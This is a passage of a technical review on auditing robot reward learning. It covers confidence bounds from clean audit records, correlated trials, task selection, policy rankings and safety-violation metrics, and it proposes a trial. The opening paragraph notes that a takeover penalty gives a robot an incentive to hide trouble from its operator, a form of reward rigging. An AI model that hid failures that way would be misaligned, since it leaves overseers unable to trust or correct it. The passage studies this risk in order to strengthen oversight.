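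An operator who can take over judges the robot during the attempt. RLIF penalises the robot for being taken over, so the robot can earn more reward in the same run by hiding trouble from the operator. RLIF's reward formula never changes, so this doesn't strictly meet the definition of rigging, but the incentive is similar.

Armstrong and colleagues address this by defining the right reward as the one the process would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. The agent then can't change which reward is right by acting differently. In the grid where both parents would say "doctor", this raised the true return from −0.1 to 0.9.

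The closest equivalent in an audit loop would be to use only verdicts on recordings of a fixed policy, but Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected all their comparisons at the start. Reviewers have to judge new behaviour to correct it, and this gives the behaviour some influence over the reward.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the reviewers see everything, judge correctly and pass all 300 segments they watch. If each segment fails independently with probability p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5% gives

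$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

With no failures observed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

At a failure rate of 1% per segment, a task of 50 segments would include at least one failure about 39% of the time. Counting whole tasks gives the same answer, since 300 segments make up only six tasks, and six tasks without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%. To reduce the bound for a whole task to 1%, reviewers would have to pass about 300 tasks, or 15,000 segments, without a failure.

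A robot that fails nearly two tasks in five could therefore have a perfect pass fraction on its specification sheet. The ± figure on Bharadhwaj's sheet wouldn't reveal this, because it measures disagreement between reviewers and is zero if they agree on every segment, however few they watched.

Many robot tests have too few trials to measure a success rate precisely. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that after 20 successes in 20 trials, the two-sided 95% interval for the success rate extends down to 83.2%. For HIL-SERL's 100 successes in 100 trials, the same calculation gives a lower limit of 96.4%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 60% and a 70% success rate, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 356 independent trials per policy.

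### Why the real bound is weaker

Segments are rarely independent. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. Suppose the 300 segments come from 30 runs of ten segments each, and the correlation between segments from the same run is 0.5. A standard correction divides 300 by 1 + 9 × 0.5, which gives the equivalent of about 55 independent segments. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 1% to about 5%.

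Reviewers also rarely see a random sample of runs. ITERS shows them the highest-scoring runs, and RLSF shows them runs with unfamiliar situations. Selecting runs this way helps training, but the resulting pass rate applies only to the selected runs.

The choice of tasks can matter even more. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose robot systems at 124 sites, including homes and factories. Evaluators chose the tasks and rated their difficulty from 1 to 10. The success rate was 30.7% on tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4% on those rated 9 or 10. The robots and types of task also varied, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference. But an auditor who chose mostly easy tasks would get a flattering result.

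Repeated audits also make it more likely that a policy passes by chance, because engineers keep revising and testing until one does. Suppose none of the revisions helps and the true failure rate stays at 1%. One audit of 300 segments has about a 5% chance of finding no failures, but over 20 such audits, the chance that at least one finds none is about 63%. If engineers stop at the first clean audit and report only that one, the 95% bound no longer provides 95% confidence.

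*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes a statistical test that lets engineers check results as trials come in. It also works with finer scores than pass or fail, which can reduce the number of trials needed. But the test is designed to compare policies, so it can show that one is better without showing that either is safe.

Finally, the bound applies only to the policy that produced the segments. Pass marks collected during training come from many different policies, most of which no longer exist. According to *Physical AI*, even changing how often the controller acts or how much past observation it uses creates a different system to evaluate. Bharadhwaj's plan to verify the robot after training avoids this problem as long as nobody updates the policy afterwards. After any update, the verification has to start again with a fresh random sample.

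Simulated runs could reduce the physical testing needed for repeated verification. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few physical runs with many simulated ones to produce a valid confidence interval for physical performance. The method assumes that the physical test environments are an independent random sample of those where the robot will work. The simulated runs help only to the extent that they predict the physical results.

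### Rankings from physical trials

RoboArena uses varied tests instead of standardised ones. Evaluators at seven institutions chose their own scenes and tasks for a Franka arm, ran two policies one after the other under closely matched conditions, and recorded which they preferred and why. They made 612 comparisons of seven policies.

To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from pairwise comparisons matched this full evaluation better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

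This is strong evidence for using blind comparisons in varied settings to choose between policies. But a ranking doesn't include a failure rate, and the best of seven policies may still be unreliable. Atreya and colleagues also found that evaluators often gave two policies the same progress score but preferred one, for example because it moved more confidently. A robot may also look confident while doing something unsafe, such as moving a full cup quickly past a laptop.

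RoboColosseum shows that a robot policy can outperform others and still fail most tasks. In 5,699 blind comparisons of systems that had not been trained on the specific tasks, MolmoAct2 led the five specialised robot policies in all six task categories. Its expected score against an average system was between 58% and 77%, where 50% would be a tie. Yet it completed only 6% to 13% of tasks, depending on the category, and no system exceeded 13% in any category.

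Another part of the study trained each policy on 100 demonstrations per task. One policy, π0.5, succeeded in 93.6% of trials with a two-armed robot. However, the policies' rankings agreed only weakly across types of robot, so a good result on one type is little evidence of how a policy will rank on another.

These scores also don't distinguish a dangerous policy from one that harmlessly makes no progress. In the part of the study with demonstrations, operators could stop a run that risked damage, and the researchers scored it as a failure with no progress. For safety reasons, they also abandoned one policy's microwave test after nine trials and another's drawer test after one, and scored the remaining trials as zero.

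### Are more successful policies safer?

Many of SafeManip's safety rules concern the order of events. One rule requires a grasp to stay stable from when the robot picks up an object until it lets go. The software counts violations per opportunity, so a robot doesn't look less safe merely because it grasps more objects.

The results don't show whether more capable policies are generally safer or more dangerous. On LIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks, policies with higher success rates had fewer violations per opportunity (a correlation of −0.99). On RoboCasa365, a set of kitchen tasks, the correlation was +0.66, but it was based on only five policies and was not statistically significant. Huang and colleagues conclude that the most capable policies are often the least safe per opportunity, but the results from those five policies don't establish this.

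A more controlled comparison used one model, GR00T N1.5, trained in three ways. Its success rate ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%, while violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055. With better training, violations of the rule for stable grasps fell from 0.044 to 0.025, so someone who audited only the grasps would have concluded that the robot had become safer. But failures to get liquids or objects into the intended container rose from 0.038 to 0.082.

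On RoboCasa365, the rate of violations per opportunity also roughly doubled from the shortest tasks to the longest, and the share of runs with at least one violation rose from 12% to 60%. Extrapolating from the failure rate on short tasks, as in the 50-segment calculation, could therefore underestimate the risk of a long task.

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on 200 simulated household tasks with safety rules such as not toppling objects. After training on safe demonstrations, each policy still broke a rule in between 6% and 21% of its successful runs. Two policies had nearly equal success rates, 32.0% and 31.8%, but broke rules in 23.8% and 17.5% of all runs, respectively.

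A robot can also look safe by doing nothing. Before that training, three policies followed the rules in 78% to 83% of runs while almost never completing a task. In between half and four-fifths of those apparently safe runs, the robot never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore separate how often the robot engages with the task from how often it breaks a rule when it does:

$$\text{violation rate} = \text{share of runs engaged} \times \text{violation rate when engaged}$$

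For π0.5, training raised engagement from 41% to 84% and cut violations during engaged runs from 54% to 21%. Its overall violation rate fell from about 22% to 18%. SmolVLA, a weaker policy, also became safer when engaged, but its overall violation rate more than doubled, from 16.8% to 37.3%, because it attempted much more.

Whether a more successful policy is safer therefore depends on the tasks, the kind of violation and whether the measure counts all runs or only those in which the robot acts. An audit needs to report together the tasks completed, the violations and how often the robot acts.

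Peng and colleagues also tested three policies in four matched settings, both in simulation and on a physical Franka arm, with 30 runs per policy in each setting. The correlation between simulated and physical results was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. With twelve pairs of results, the true correlation for violation rates could still be moderate, and the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones. The same kinds of accident occurred in both, such as knocking over an object before opening a drawer. Simulation is therefore useful for finding hazards, but its violation rate may not hold on a physical robot.

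### Evidence of fewer harmful events

The most direct evidence for an audit loop would be a physical trial showing that it reduced harm. Bharadhwaj's proposal includes no experiment, and the closest physical tests measure somewhat different things.

Feldman and colleagues used a reviewer's verdicts to guard a drone's controller rather than retrain it. Luo and colleagues reduced wrong-drawer failures on a physical arm by editing the images that their learned judge scored, so the improvement didn't come from human verdicts.

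Marta and colleagues' test comes closer to answering this question because it revised a reward and counted near-collisions by a physical four-legged robot. The robot had fewer near-collisions with FLoRA than with SURF, but with only 20 runs each, the difference could be due to chance. A program also supplied the preferences, and the test compared ways of revising a reward but had no group that kept the original.

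A trial to settle the question could randomly assign policies for the cup robot to two groups. In the first, reviewers' verdicts would be used to revise the reward throughout training. In the second, people would design and test a reward before training, then leave it fixed. Both groups would receive the same number of hours of human work, because otherwise any benefit might come from the extra effort rather than from the audit loop.

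The researchers would then freeze every policy and test it on randomly chosen tasks, including some with hazards that the reviewers had never seen. They would weigh the cup before and after each attempt, record contact forces and film the whole table. Assessors who didn't know how each policy had been trained would count harmful events and completed tasks, and note whether the robot had engaged with the task. The researchers would also need to report any damage during training, since a loop that causes many accidents may not be worth using even if it produces a safer robot.

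If the fixed reward led to harm in 5% of attempts, the trial would need about 900 attempts per group for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction to 2.5%. Ten policies with 90 attempts each would be enough only if attempts by the same policy were independent. If those attempts had a correlation of just 0.02, each group would need about 28 policies and 2,500 attempts.

That trial would be large but feasible. Training 56 policies would take about 112 hours of robot time at HIL-SERL's average of about two hours per task. As for testing, Nguyen and colleagues completed 5,699 comparisons, each with two attempts, in 41 days.
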